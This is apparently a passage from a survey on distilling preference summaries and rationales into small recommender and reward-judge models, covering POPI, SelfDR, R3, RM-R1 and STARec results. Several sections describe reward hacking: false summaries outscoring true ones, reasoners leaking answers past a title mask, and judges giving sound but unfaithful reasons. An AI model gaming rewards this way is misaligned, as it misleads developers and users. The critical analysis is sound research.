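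But training both models together could produce summaries that work for that pair and are useless to any other model. Chen and colleagues observed something like this when they alternated between training a summariser and training the model that used its summaries. The summaries grew to about 2,050 tokens. When the original, untrained version of the second model used them, its replies beat unpersonalised ones only 17% of the time. Summaries from a summariser trained against a fixed model averaged 223 tokens, and replies based on them won 53% of the time.

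The PLUS summaries remained useful to other models, perhaps because the prompts used to write them asked for fewer than 50 or 100 words. When Nam and colleagues gave the summaries to GPT-4o, its accuracy in predicting new people's choices rose from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1 was already more accurate than GPT-4o, and its accuracy stayed at 74.35% with the summaries.

### Keeping the other model fixed

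POPI avoids a private code by training the summariser first, against a fixed response model. The response model can learn afterwards, but this step is optional. Given a request x, a reply the person chose (y_c) and one they rejected (y_r), the loss for summary z is

ℓ = −log σ(β log [π(y_c | x, z) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x, z) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

Here π is the response model's probability of a reply given the summary, π_ref is a fixed model's probability of the same reply without the summary, and β sets the scale. The loss falls when the summary raises the probability of the chosen reply more than that of the rejected one. For each person, the summariser writes eight summaries, and training makes the ones with the lowest losses more likely. A penalty limits how much training changes the way the summariser writes.

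Chen and colleagues tested POPI with 3-billion-parameter Llama models on explanations for readers at five levels of education, on media reviews and on role-play conversations. Each simulated user had a hidden persona. GPT-4o saw the persona and judged whether a personalised reply suited it better than a reply written with no information about the user. These are the percentages of comparisons that the personalised reply won:

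| Information given to the response model | Explanations | Reviews | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's past examples | 49.3 | 53.5 | 35.3 |
| Untrained summary | 47.4 | 57.7 | 39.4 |
| POPI summary | 63.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 |

For the explanations, the POPI summaries averaged 53 tokens, the untrained ones 536 and the past examples 3,175. When the researchers asked the untrained summariser for short summaries, its summaries averaged 79 tokens and won 47.5% of comparisons, the same as before, so the gain didn't come from brevity.

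The summaries also worked well with eight models that had played no part in training, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, personalised replies beat replies without personalisation in 71% of comparisons for explanations and 80% for reviews. On explanations, summaries from the trained 3-billion-parameter model did better than those from an untrained 90-billion-parameter model, which won 64%. For role-play, the average win rate was 53%, and with Claude it was only 38%, so the summaries made Claude's replies worse than no personalisation. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker role-play results to the input, eight pairs of replies on scattered topics that reveal little about the persona.

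Imitation and reinforcement learning can also work together. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) presents AlignXplore+, which first trains by imitation on examples built by generating, validating and merging summaries, then applies reinforcement learning. Its average score over eight tests was 73.7% with imitation alone, 74.2% with reinforcement learning alone and 76.7% with both. Most of the improvement came from two tests. Using both stages added only about a point on MovieLens, a film dataset, and did slightly worse than one of the single stages on two tests of reply style and expertise.

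AlignXplore+ can also update an existing summary as new behaviour comes in. Updating lowered the average to 74.8% but raised the MovieLens score from 75.8% to 77.2%, so a film service might not need to reread Mara's whole history each month. STARec also combines the two kinds of training, and its reward for summaries is covered in its own section below.

### How a false summary can earn the higher reward

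Chen and colleagues show that POPI's average loss has three parts:

L = KL(P ‖ P_π) + C − I(y_c ≻ y_r ; z | x)

The first term measures how far the response model's predictions are from the real probabilities of each choice, given the summary. C is a constant. I is mutual information, here the amount of information the summary provides about the person's choice beyond what the request provides. Training therefore favours summaries that are informative about choices, but the formula has no term for whether the summaries are true.

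Suppose again that Mara really chooses by length and not by quietness. She compares 100 pairs of films and picks the shorter one every time. In 80 of those pairs, the shorter film is also the quieter one. The predictor can tell which film is quieter but has no running times. With the summary "likes quiet films", it gives the quieter film a probability of 0.8. With "likes short films", it can only guess. Using the PLUS reward, the averages are:

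| Summary | True of Mara? | Probability given to her choice | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes quiet films | No | 0.8 in 80 pairs, 0.2 in 20 | −0.50 |
| Likes short films | Yes | 0.5 in every pair | −0.69 |

The false summary scores higher than the true one. If Mara corrected it, her recommendations would get worse, and a developer watching the scores might conclude that she doesn't know her own taste. The problem is that the predictor isn't given running times. With them, the true summary would score close to 0, the maximum. Chen and colleagues themselves describe a version of this problem, in which a summariser trained against a fixed model may leave out information that the model can't use.

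Learning from use removes some false traits. In Pets, the untrained summariser wrote that one user "prefers short, factual information", when the user's choices depended on the kind of animal. The trained summariser named the animal, because doing so helped the reward model. But a trait that is closely correlated with the real cause, as quietness is here, also helps with prediction, so it remains after training.

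Checking the summary against past choices has the same limit. *PREDICT* (2024) describes a method that breaks an inferred preference into separate claims, then has a language model rate how strongly each of the person's examples confirms or contradicts each claim. For Mara, this would remove "likes science fiction", because she gave *Transformers* two stars, and keep the rest of the summary. Testing the summary as a whole might discard the accurate claims too. But the method couldn't show whether she cares about quietness, running time or release year, because all three fit her five ratings.

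The false summary starts to produce bad recommendations when the quiet films are not the short ones. It would recommend the 1972 *Solaris*, which is slow, thoughtful and nearly three hours long, and hide *Dredd*, a violent action film that runs 95 minutes. One review in which Mara complained about a film's length could show that length matters to her, so it is worth including reviews in the input where they exist.

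### What the scores miss

Prediction is the most common test of a summary, but the score depends on both the summary and the predictor. GPT-4o's summaries scored poorly in the PLUS experiment, but they may have been accurate descriptions that a small reward model couldn't use. A good score can also depend little on what the summary says about the individual, as the results for new people in PRISM show.

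Another test compares the summary with a profile that the experimenter already knows, which is easy with simulated users because their personas are written in advance. For a user with a child persona, POPI's trained summary correctly mentions simple definitions and language suited to children. But POPI's main scores come from comparing replies rather than summaries, so a summary could omit half the persona or add something false without losing a comparison. Measuring how much of the persona a summary covers would reveal omissions but not false additions.

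For real people, the closest thing to a known profile is what they say about themselves. PRISM's participants rated how much they cared about eight qualities in an assistant, from 0 to 100. One participant gave five qualities 100, and almost any summary would agree with those ratings. Nam and colleagues also used these ratings to train a judge, which chose GPT-4o's replies with a PLUS summary over its ordinary replies 72% of the time. The same kind of judge picked the reply that new participants had preferred only 62.3% of the time, so the 72% is fairly weak evidence that people would like the personalised replies better.

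Human raters can catch errors that these scores miss, but they mostly have the same evidence as the model. Fang and colleagues asked three people to rate the reasons that Reason4Rec and DeepSeek-R1 gave in 100 cases. On a scale up to 5, Reason4Rec scored 4.43 for persuasiveness and DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.34. For agreement with the person's past reviews, the scores were 3.85 and 3.67. Persuasiveness is close to plausibility, so a rater who had only Mara's star ratings would find the model's explanation, quietness, convincing.

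Fang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each reason with the review the person later wrote of the same item. This is a better test of whether the reason is true, because the review may give the person's own reason. However, two texts about the same album will overlap somewhat whatever reasons they give. On music, Reason4Rec scored 80.5 out of 100 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.6.

Nam and colleagues suggest showing people their summaries and inviting them to make changes. That would catch obvious mistakes, but Mara may never have noticed that length matters to her. A developer could learn more by offering her pairs of films for which the possible explanations predict different choices. If she keeps picking films like *Dredd* over films like *Solaris*, the summary about quietness is probably wrong, even if it predicted her earlier choices well.

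## Learning to give reasons for recommendations and judgments

A rationale is harder to test than a summary of Mara's taste because it concerns a single choice, while developers can test the summary on dozens of her choices. Researchers who distil rationales also usually prioritise better choices over good explanations. It therefore matters whether the student in the finished system writes the rationale before deciding, after deciding, or not at all.

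### Reasons for recommending an item

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Can Small Language Models be Good Reasoners for Sequential Recommendation?*, had ChatGPT read a shopper's purchases and reason in three steps. It summarised the shopper's preferences, named categories or brands that might suit them, and suggested five products. The researchers then trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 2,000 of its responses. In the resulting system, SLIM, another model turns the Llama model's text into a vector, which an ordinary recommender combines with the purchase history.

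The researchers tested SLIM by having recommenders rank the item a person bought next against 100 random ones. For video games, one recommender's NDCG@10, multiplied by 100, was 27.5 with item descriptions alone and 31.4 with the student's rationales added. With ChatGPT's rationales it was 31.6, only slightly higher than with the student's.

They also ranked items using the text alone, first with each step separately and then with all three together. For video games, the preference summary scored 13.8, the categories 16.8, the suggested products 20.2, and all three together 22.0. The preference summary reads most like an explanation but helped least, and much of the benefit came from naming products outright. For home goods, the full text scored 4.5, the same as a random order would.

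In *RDRec* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a 7-billion-parameter Llama model read each review and wrote one sentence about the customer's preference and one about the item. The student, T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters, learned to write these sentences and to recommend items as separate tasks. For beauty products, training on these sentences raised NDCG@10 from 17.0 to 21.6 when the student recommended new items in general, but only from 4.8 to 5.0 when it predicted the next purchase in a sequence. As in Hsieh and colleagues' two-task training, the student did not use a rationale to make recommendations, so it must have benefited from the extra training itself.

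The RDRec paper acknowledges an "unfaithful reasoning problem", in which the model can recommend the right item while misreading what the person thinks of it. Llama, the teacher model, made a similar mistake with a review that called a book cute for a nephew who was "all about trucks and machines", but not worth buying for a child with no interest in construction. It inferred that the reviewer likes things that are "not necessarily related to construction or machines".

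In both systems the rationale is mainly a training aid or an input. In *ReasoningRec*, Bismay, Dong and Caverlee (2024) instead trained a student to show its reasons to the user, though they too call the explanations "a side effect". Their teacher, Mixtral 8x7B, wrote a short description of each item and a profile of each person based on their early history. It was then shown the person's actual verdict on each item and wrote a reason for the like or dislike. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, was trained on up to 256 examples and learned to write "Prediction: Yes" or "Prediction: No" before its reasons.

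The researchers measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one. Guessing gives 0.5. TALLRec, an earlier method, trained the same small model on decisions alone. These are the results with 256 examples:

| Training | Films | Fashion | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only (TALLRec) | 0.659 | 0.753 | 0.742 |
| Reasons and item descriptions | 0.662 | 0.779 | 0.792 |
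| Reasons and profiles | 0.681 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Reasons, descriptions and profiles | 0.744 | 0.786 | 0.798 |

The full system beat TALLRec on all three datasets, but every version with reasons also had more information about the person or the items. The table has no version with the profiles and descriptions but without the reasons, so the reasons may have contributed little to the improvement. On films, a student with reasons and descriptions was only slightly better than TALLRec.

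A test of the untrained teacher comes closer to isolating the effect of reasons. When Mixtral had only item titles, asking it for reasons lowered its AUC on fashion from 0.620 to 0.593. When it also had descriptions and profiles, asking for reasons raised the AUC from 0.646 to 0.731. But the prompt asked for the prediction before the reasons. If Mixtral followed that order, the reasons could not have affected the prediction, and the gain must have come from the different instructions.

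The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes explanations written for users from those meant to reveal a model's own process. ReasoningRec's reasons can serve as explanations for users, but they are poor evidence of the student model's process because it writes them after it has answered.

Bismay and colleagues scored reasons by how similar in meaning they were to those Mixtral wrote after seeing the person's verdict. On films, the student scored 0.724, while Mixtral scored 0.658 when it wrote reasons without seeing the verdict. The student had therefore learned to imitate the reasons of a teacher that knows the verdict, but these scores don't measure whether the reasons were true of the person. The researchers leave open whether such explanations "reflect actual user motivations".

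### Rewarding reasons that help another model

*SelfDR* uses rationales only in training and drops them from the finished product. Its student reads a person's history and 20 candidate items and outputs a single character that identifies its choice. Training works like this:

1. A reasoner sees the person's history and the item they actually chose next, and writes why they might have chosen it.
2. A frozen recommender, whose parameters do not change, reads the history, the candidates and the rationale, and picks an item. If it picks the right one, the reasoner gets a reward, and reinforcement learning makes similar rationales more likely.
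3. The researchers train a recommender on the task and copy it. One copy becomes the teacher, which also reads the finished reasoner's rationales. Its parameters then stay fixed.
4. The other copy, the student, learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the 20 candidates without seeing the rationales.

All these models start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the teacher has more information than the student but no more parameters.

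A rationale that contains no reasoning could earn the full reward in step 2. The reasoner knows the answer, so it could write "this person wants *2001: A Space Odyssey*", and the recommender could copy the title. SelfDR therefore instructs the reasoner not to repeat the item's details. A program also masks any three or more consecutive words that match the title before the recommender reads the rationale.

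The mask can't stop every leak. The title *Ex Machina* would get through because it has only two words. So would "the film about a programmer who tests a robot's mind", which identifies the film almost as well. A description that precise partly gives a reason and partly reveals the answer, and the reward can't separate the two.

On a sample of clothing purchases from the training data, the recommender picked the right item 37.3% of the time without rationales. It reached 40.7% with rationales from the untrained Llama model and 55.2% with rationales from the trained reasoner. Some of that improvement probably comes from hints about the answer, which the reasoner can give only because it has seen the right item.

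The student can still learn from these better predictions. Its loss combines the correct answers with the teacher's probabilities:

L = (1 − α) L_label + α Σ_j p_T(j) log [p_T(j) / p_S(j)]

L_label is the usual loss on the item the person chose, and p_T(j) and p_S(j) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for candidate j. If the teacher gives *Ex Machina* 0.6 and *Gattaca* 0.3, the student learns that *Gattaca* was also a plausible choice, as in Hinton and colleagues' original distillation. The weight α varies by example and drops sharply when the teacher ranks the chosen item lower than the student does.

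The clothing data give a direct comparison with further training on decisions alone:

| Further training | Correct first pick | NDCG@5 × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94% | 2.15 |
| Correct answers only | 0.92% | 2.14 |
| Teacher's probabilities only | 1.15% | 2.26 |
| Both, with changing α | 1.18% | 2.28 |

The percentages are low because another recommender first chose the 20 candidates from about 23,000 items, and the right item often wasn't among them. The full method made over a quarter more correct first picks than extra training on the answers did. The improvement also carried over to a different catalogue. A student trained on clothing picked the right home product 0.95% of the time, up from 0.76% before distillation.

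The gain from the teacher's probabilities alone must come from the rationales, because without them the teacher would give the same probabilities as the student did before distillation. The content of the rationales also mattered, since the final student did worse on all three datasets when the researchers replaced their reasoner with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku or DeepSeek-V3. These models are old, and nobody had trained them on this reward.

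The student is also fast because it outputs only one character. It took 109 milliseconds per request, while a competing system that reasons before each recommendation took 665. The student gives no reasons, so it can't mislead Mara with them, but it also can't tell her why it chose a film. The researchers judged the rationales by the resulting recommendations and did not check them against customers' actual reasons.

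A service could also store the teacher's reasoning outside the student. *rEDMRec* (Nguyen, Le and Nguyen, 2026) saves it as notes that a student with 3 to 20 billion parameters looks up when it ranks items. Another model can add, change or delete notes without retraining the student. On MovieLens films, the method's first pick was correct up to 13.3% more often than that of the next best method. When the researchers removed one kind of note at a time, they found that notes on recent context helped students of every size, but removing some of the other kinds improved the strongest students. Because the student's parameters stay fixed, these removals directly test whether the written reasoning affects its choices.

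### Reasons for preferring one answer

Developers can also use distilled rationales to train a model to judge other models' answers. They use such judges as reward models when they train chatbots, so a judge that favours long answers can teach a chatbot to pad its answers. A written rationale might reveal such a bias, if it gives the actual basis for the verdict.

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained judge models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to write a reasoning trace, then a short explanation and a score. The judge can score one answer from 1 to 5, choose the better of two, or decide whether an answer is right. It receives a rubric that describes what each score means, so a developer could ask it to judge film recommendations by how well they fit Mara's taste without training a new model.

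DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training text for 20,000 examples. It was given the task, the answers and the rubric, but not the correct score. About a fifth of its traces were too wordy or repetitive, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini shorten any example longer than 4,096 tokens. They instructed it to remove redundant loops while keeping the tone and the order of thought. They then discarded every example with a wrong score, which left about 14,000. They also made a smaller set of about 4,000 harder examples by removing those that a 4-billion-parameter model got right five times out of five without reasoning.

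They then left out parts of the training text to see which mattered. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of a 14-billion-parameter judge on two tests of choosing the better answer:

| Training text | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 81.5 | 88.7 |
| Explanation and score | 71.2 | 82.6 |
| Trace and score | 83.1 | 90.2 |
| Trace, explanation and score | 83.5 | 90.2 |

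Performance on RM-Bench fell 12 points without the trace but hardly at all without the explanation. The trace has probably already determined the judge's score by the time the judge writes the explanation. The researchers kept the explanation because it is the part a busy reader would look at.

The 12 points overstate what the judge learned from the teacher's reasoning, because the original model could already reason before answering and training it without traces made it worse. This resembles the loss of traces that Twist and colleagues observed. The full method gained two points over the original model. It helped a 4-billion-parameter judge more, raising its accuracy on RM-Bench from 74.0% to 80.6%, compared with 78.8% for DeepSeek-R1 itself.

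Anugraha and colleagues also checked the teacher's traces by hand. On a scale from 1 to 3, 93 traces averaged 2.9 for factual correctness and 2.8 for logical coherence. In a second check, 84 shortened traces averaged 2.8 for faithfulness, meaning how well they preserved the reasoning of the long versions, and 2.7 for keeping the original style. The faithfulness rating does not measure whether either version describes how DeepSeek-R1 reached its score.

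The high marks are encouraging but limited evidence. The paper's authors did the rating themselves, and the number of ratings suggests only one person rated each trace for correctness and coherence. They drew their sample from examples that had already passed the filter for correct scores. The ratings cover the teacher's text, so they don't show how good the students' reasons are.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the judges in *RM-R1* with both distillation and reinforcement learning. For distillation, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's o3 to justify the choice recorded in the data, and trained on about 8,700 of the resulting traces. For an ordinary chat request, RM-R1 writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion, then compares the answers. For a mathematics or coding problem, it solves the problem itself before looking at the answers.

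A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on only the distillation data averaged 79.2% over three tests when it learned from the traces and 76.6% when it learned from the verdicts alone. Most of the gain came from one test, RMB, where accuracy rose from 66.9% to 72.0%. On RewardBench, the difference was only 0.2 points. With the full data and reinforcement learning, the judge averaged 81.2%, compared with 77.4% for training on verdicts alone. The traces helped even though the teacher was given the verdict and argued for it. The study did not compare them with traces written without the answer, which might have helped more.

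The reinforcement learning reward is 1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one, so, like an outcome filter, it does not depend on the quality of the argument.

The researchers chose a comparison of two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease to illustrate the quality of RM-R1's reasoning. A judge trained without distillation chose the wrong answer, praising its long and tidy list. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and chose the right one. The researchers take this as a sign that the model faithfully follows its own rubric. However, one of RM-R1's reasons was doubtful. It said that vision loss, which the losing answer listed, was untypical of the disease, but vision loss is a recognised complication.

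### Right verdicts for poor reasons

In 2026, researchers began to measure this problem and train models to avoid it. *R-Align* (2026) introduces the term "Spurious Correctness" for a judge that picks the preferred answer but justifies the choice with unsound reasoning. Suppose two chatbots recommend a film to Mara. One suggests *Gattaca* in a sentence, and the other suggests *Armageddon* in three paragraphs. A judge might correctly prefer the first answer, but only because it is shorter. That judge would choose wrongly when the longer answer recommended the better film.

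*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward that compares the judge's reasons with reasons given by people:

R_final = R_rationale × R_outcome

R_rationale = Σ_k [P@k × I(k)] / |R_h|

R_outcome depends on whether the verdict is right. |R_h| is the number of human reasons, I(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and P@k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match.

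For example, people might have preferred the *Gattaca* answer because it fits Mara's taste and doesn't give away the ending. If the judge lists taste, politeness and the ending, in that order, its first and third reasons match, and R_rationale is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If it lists politeness first, its second and third reasons match, and R_rationale falls to (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. Because of the multiplication, a right verdict with none of the human reasons gets a reward of zero.

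This is a stricter standard than accuracy, but it requires human reasons for every training example. *Judging the Justification* (2026) presents DECERT, a method that doesn't need them. DECERT checks whether a rationale is valid and supports the verdict. When a judge reaches the same correct verdict several times, DECERT pairs a stronger rationale with a weaker one and trains the judge to prefer the stronger. In tests on two model families, this improved both the verdicts and the rationales.

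Both methods assess more than fluency and accuracy, but neither examines the computation behind the verdict. A judge that still chooses by length could learn to write about taste and spoilers because those reasons are rewarded more. Its rationale would then be sound but unfaithful. If it instead wrote "I chose the shorter one", the reason would be poor but faithful, and useful because a developer could see the fault and correct it.

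### Reasons for what shoppers do

A user simulator is a model that stands in for a person and predicts what they would click, buy or rate. A shop could use one to test a new page before real customers see it. The small model that Thakur and colleagues trained to imitate people's film ratings was a simple simulator, and it did slightly better with GPT-4o's explanations than with profiles alone.

Shops have detailed records of what people do but much less information about why. A developer who wants a simulator to give reasons can either have a model write them after the fact or use the reasons people gave for their own actions.

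SelfDR's reasoner generates reasons for real purchases. In one clothing example, its output mentions that the customer has bought gifts before and suggests that the new item is for a younger relative or friend. This guess is plausible and could help a recommender, but the model was given only the purchase data, with no explanation from the customer.

Reviews are the closest thing in these datasets to people's own reasons. SelfDR reports that reviews work less well as training text because much of what people write is unrelated to the choice. Fang and colleagues' experiments with reasons based on reviews suggest the same.

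A true reason can be bad training text if the student model cannot infer it. Suppose Mara chose a film because her sister worked on it. Her ratings contain no evidence of this, so a student trained on that reason would learn to invent facts about people's lives. "She likes quiet science fiction" may be less true of that choice, but the student can find support for it in her history. A simulator trained on machine-written reasons may therefore predict behaviour better while explaining it less accurately.

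Reviews also come at the wrong time, because people write them after using an item, when they know how it turned out, whereas a simulator has to predict what they will do beforehand. A shop could ask customers for their reasons as they choose, but the question might change what they do. Their answers could also be wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson showed.

To compare the two kinds of reason fairly, a developer could train three simulators on the same purchases: one with no reasons, one with machine-written reasons and one with the customers' own. Their predictions of later purchases would show which training worked best. The developer could also compare the simulators' reasons with what customers said about those later purchases. A close match would show that a simulator had learned what customers say about their choices, though it might still be predicting those choices from something else, such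 as price.

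## Imitation followed by reinforcement learning: the STARec system

STARec simulates the users of a film or music service. It gives each user an agent, a language model with a written memory of that person's taste. The agent ranks items, compares its ranking with the person's feedback and rewrites its summary of what the person likes. Wu and colleagues trained the model behind these agents in two stages. It first learned to imitate a larger model's text, and then reinforcement learning rewarded it for good rankings. The researchers measured the rankings after each stage, which helps to distinguish what the model learned by imitation from what it learned afterwards.

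### One turn of the loop

Suppose Mara's agent starts with the summary "likes science fiction". One turn then goes like this:

1. The agent reads the summary, Mara's viewing history, her age, gender and occupation, and a list of candidate films with their release years and genres.
2. It writes a trace, then ranks the films and adds a short rationale to each.
3. A film near the top counts as a prediction that Mara will like it, and a film near the bottom as a prediction that she won't.
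4. The agent receives Mara's verdict on one film. It had put *Transformers* near the top, and she gave it two stars.
5. It reads the old summary, the details of the film, its own prediction and her verdict. It then writes a second trace and a new summary, such as "likes quiet science fiction, dislikes loud action films".

The new summary goes into the next ranking prompt. Wu and colleagues call ranking "fast thinking" and updating the summary "slow thinking", although the model writes a reasoning trace in both steps.

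### A teacher that was once a student

The teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is one of the six models that DeepSeek trained on its 800,000 examples, so the STARec students learn from a model that itself learned to reason by imitation. The students are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 training users and 1,000 test users from each of two datasets, MovieLens 1M for films and Amazon's reviews of CDs and vinyl.

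Scripts checked the format of the teacher's rankings, rationales and preference summaries, and discarded any text without a trace, a ranking, the expected words about preferences or an item the person had liked. From the rest, the researchers kept the examples with higher NDCG. They don't give the cut-off, so it isn't clear whether a ranking with *Ex Machina* in third place, which scores 0.5, would be kept.

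For some failed rankings, the researchers told the teacher what was wrong and asked it to try again, a step called "prompt error + rethink". If they told it that *Ex Machina* should have ranked higher, the new trace would be answer-conditioned, with the risks that brings. If they told it only that the ranking didn't suit Mara, it would still have to work out why. Wu and colleagues don't quote the messages, so we can't tell how much of the answer the teacher was given. They also didn't train a student without the corrected examples, so the effect of those examples is unknown.

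The students trained on the resulting set by SFT, with three passes through the data.

### Comparing rankings with each other

Wu and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) for the second stage. The student generates several rankings for the same prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. PPO, the method used for PLUS, normally needs a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward across the rankings, which saves a lot of memory.

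The reward depends only on where the right item lands:

| Rank of the right item | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.5 |
| 6 to 10 | 0 |
| 11 to 20 | −0.5 |
| Not in the top 20 | −1 |

With 20 candidates, a student earns −1 only if it leaves out the right item. Shuffling the list at random would earn −0.1 on average.

GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

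Here r_i is the reward of ranking i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose the student writes four rankings for Mara:

| Rank of *Ex Machina* | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 12 | −0.5 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.56, so the first ranking's advantage is 0.75/0.56, or 1.34. STARec uses groups of eight.

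Training then adjusts the student to increase

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t { min[ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i] − β KL }

G is the number of rankings and |o_i| is the length of ranking i in tokens, including its trace. ρ_{i,t} is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the student generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the word "quiet" in the best ranking had a probability of 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 increases J, but raising it further doesn't, which limits how much a single lucky ranking can change the student. The KL term, with weight β = 0.001, penalises the student for moving away from the model produced by the imitation stage.

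The stepped reward is coarse. Second and fifth place both earn 0.5, although their NDCG scores are 0.63 and 0.39. If all eight rankings fall in the same band, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from their ranks.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also increases the advantage when the attempts score nearly alike. If seven rankings place *Ex Machina* second and one places it first, the best one gets an advantage of 2.65. If four place it first and four place it fifteenth, the best ones get only 1, although the difference in quality is much larger.

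GRPO gives every token in a ranking the same advantage, whether or not the token helped. The trace comes before the titles, so GRPO can reinforce traces that lead to better rankings. The rationale for *Ex Machina* comes after its title. Suppose the student has put the film first and could explain the choice by its mood or by its robots. The reward is the same for both explanations, so their updates roughly cancel out over many attempts. Training therefore does not consistently favour either explanation, and nothing in the reward favours a true one.

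### Rewarding a summary through the next ranking

Wu and colleagues score a new summary indirectly, much as RLPF and PLUS do, because it has no rank of its own. The agent immediately uses the summary to rank another set of items, and the reward for that ranking is assigned to the summary. For example, the reward is 0.5 if "likes quiet science fiction" leads the agent to rank the right film third, and 0 if "likes science fiction" leads it to rank the film eighth. Training then makes the first summary more likely.

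This reward is noisy because a poor ranking can follow a good summary by chance. Unlike POPI's response model, the student also reads Mara's viewing history, so it could rank well while ignoring the summary.

One experiment suggests that the updated summaries help. When Wu and colleagues replaced the written update with a plain record of the person's interactions, the 1.5-billion-parameter student's NDCG@1 fell from 51.3 to 46.6 on films and from 66.1 to 62.4 on CDs. This doesn't show that the summaries describe people correctly, since a false summary can also improve predictions.

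### The results after each stage

Each test hides a person's last item among 19 others drawn at random. NDCG@1, multiplied by 100, is then the percentage of people for whom the right item came first. A random order would score 5 on NDCG@1 and about 23 on NDCG@10. The table includes SASRec, a conventional recommender that learns from the order in which people choose items:

| Method | Films, NDCG@1 | Films, NDCG@10 | CDs, NDCG@1 | CDs, NDCG@10 |
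|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular first | 20.5 | 49.1 | 24.1 | 47.7 |
| SASRec, same 1,000 users | 42.3 | 66.7 | 34.9 | 49.8 |
| SASRec, full data | 57.5 | 76.5 | 62.3 | 79.5 |
| Teacher, 32 billion parameters | 39.0 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 77.2 |
| 7B student after imitation | 35.6 | 60.9 | 57.3 | 74.9 |
| 7B student after reinforcement learning | 55.4 | 77.2 | 68.3 | 82.6 |

Imitation brought the student to within about three points of its teacher on NDCG@1. Reinforcement learning then added 19.8 points on films and 11.0 on CDs, taking the student well past the teacher. This was possible because the reward, unlike the imitation loss, depends on what people chose rather than on what the teacher wrote.

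Trained on the same 1,000 users, the finished student beat SASRec by 13 points on films and 33 on CDs. Wu and colleagues stress that it needed little data, which they put at 0.4% of the full set. The share seems to be higher by their own figures, since each sample contains 40,000 interactions, about 4% of the MovieLens data and 0.9% of the CD data. Unlike SASRec, a language model has also learned about many films and bands from text before this training begins.

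It may even have been trained on the test data. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) cites earlier research which found that Llama and OpenAI models had memorised parts of MovieLens 1M, and that models which had memorised more also made better recommendations. *GLoSS* (2025) cites memorisation rates of 12.9% for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model and 5.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. These figures don't cover the Qwen models in STARec. Memorisation would mostly affect the comparison with SASRec, but reinforcement learning could also have taught the student to make better use of whatever it had memorised. The CD results are useful here because they come from a different dataset, and the student also outperformed its teacher there after reinforcement learning.

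The smaller students followed the same pattern. These are their NDCG@1 scores:

| Student | Films, imitation | Films, both stages | CDs, imitation | CDs, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.7 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 61.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 33.8 | 51.3 | 56.7 | 66.1 |
| 7 billion | 35.6 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 68.3 |

After imitation, the students' size made little difference to their performance. On films, the smallest student did slightly better than the middle one, though with 1,000 test users a one-point difference could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning helped the larger students more, but after it the smallest still outperformed a teacher with 64 times as many parameters, which is encouraging for running recommenders on phones.

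### What imitation contributed

Wu and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone. It scored 26.1 on films, against 51.3 for the full system, and 41.2 on CDs, against 66.1. They conclude that imitation gives the student its basic abilities, which reinforcement learning then refines.

Imitation clearly gave this student a much better starting point. The results don't include an untrained student, so it is harder to tell how much of the total gain came from each stage. On films, reinforcement learning produced most of the 7-billion-parameter student's gain, unless the untrained model scored below 15.8, which is worse than ranking films by popularity. On CDs, imitation contributed more than reinforcement learning if the untrained model scored below 46.3, which is quite possible because the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 41.2 with reinforcement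 learning alone.

It is also unclear whether the student learned to infer tastes or mainly to write a complete list in the right format. A model that often leaves out films or breaks the format gets little useful reward, so reinforcement learning starts slowly. *Think before Recommendation* shows this with RecZero, a model that learns to predict ratings by reinforcement learning alone. Its errors grew during the first 20 training steps while it learned the format, which was easier than predicting the ratings. STARec's reinforcement learning made only one pass through its data. The STARec paper doesn't give the number of prompts, but if each of the 1,000 users supplied one, batches of 64 would allow only 16 updates. A longer run might have narrowed the gap.

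RecZero eventually learned without a teacher. On music, its predictions were off by 0.43 stars on average, compared with 0.65 for the same system trained only by imitation. A version that used both stages, called RecOne, was off by 0.38, so adding imitation reduced RecZero's error by only 0.05 stars. RecZero's reward is finer than STARec's because it rises steadily as the predicted rating approaches the real one. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches, the errors grew.

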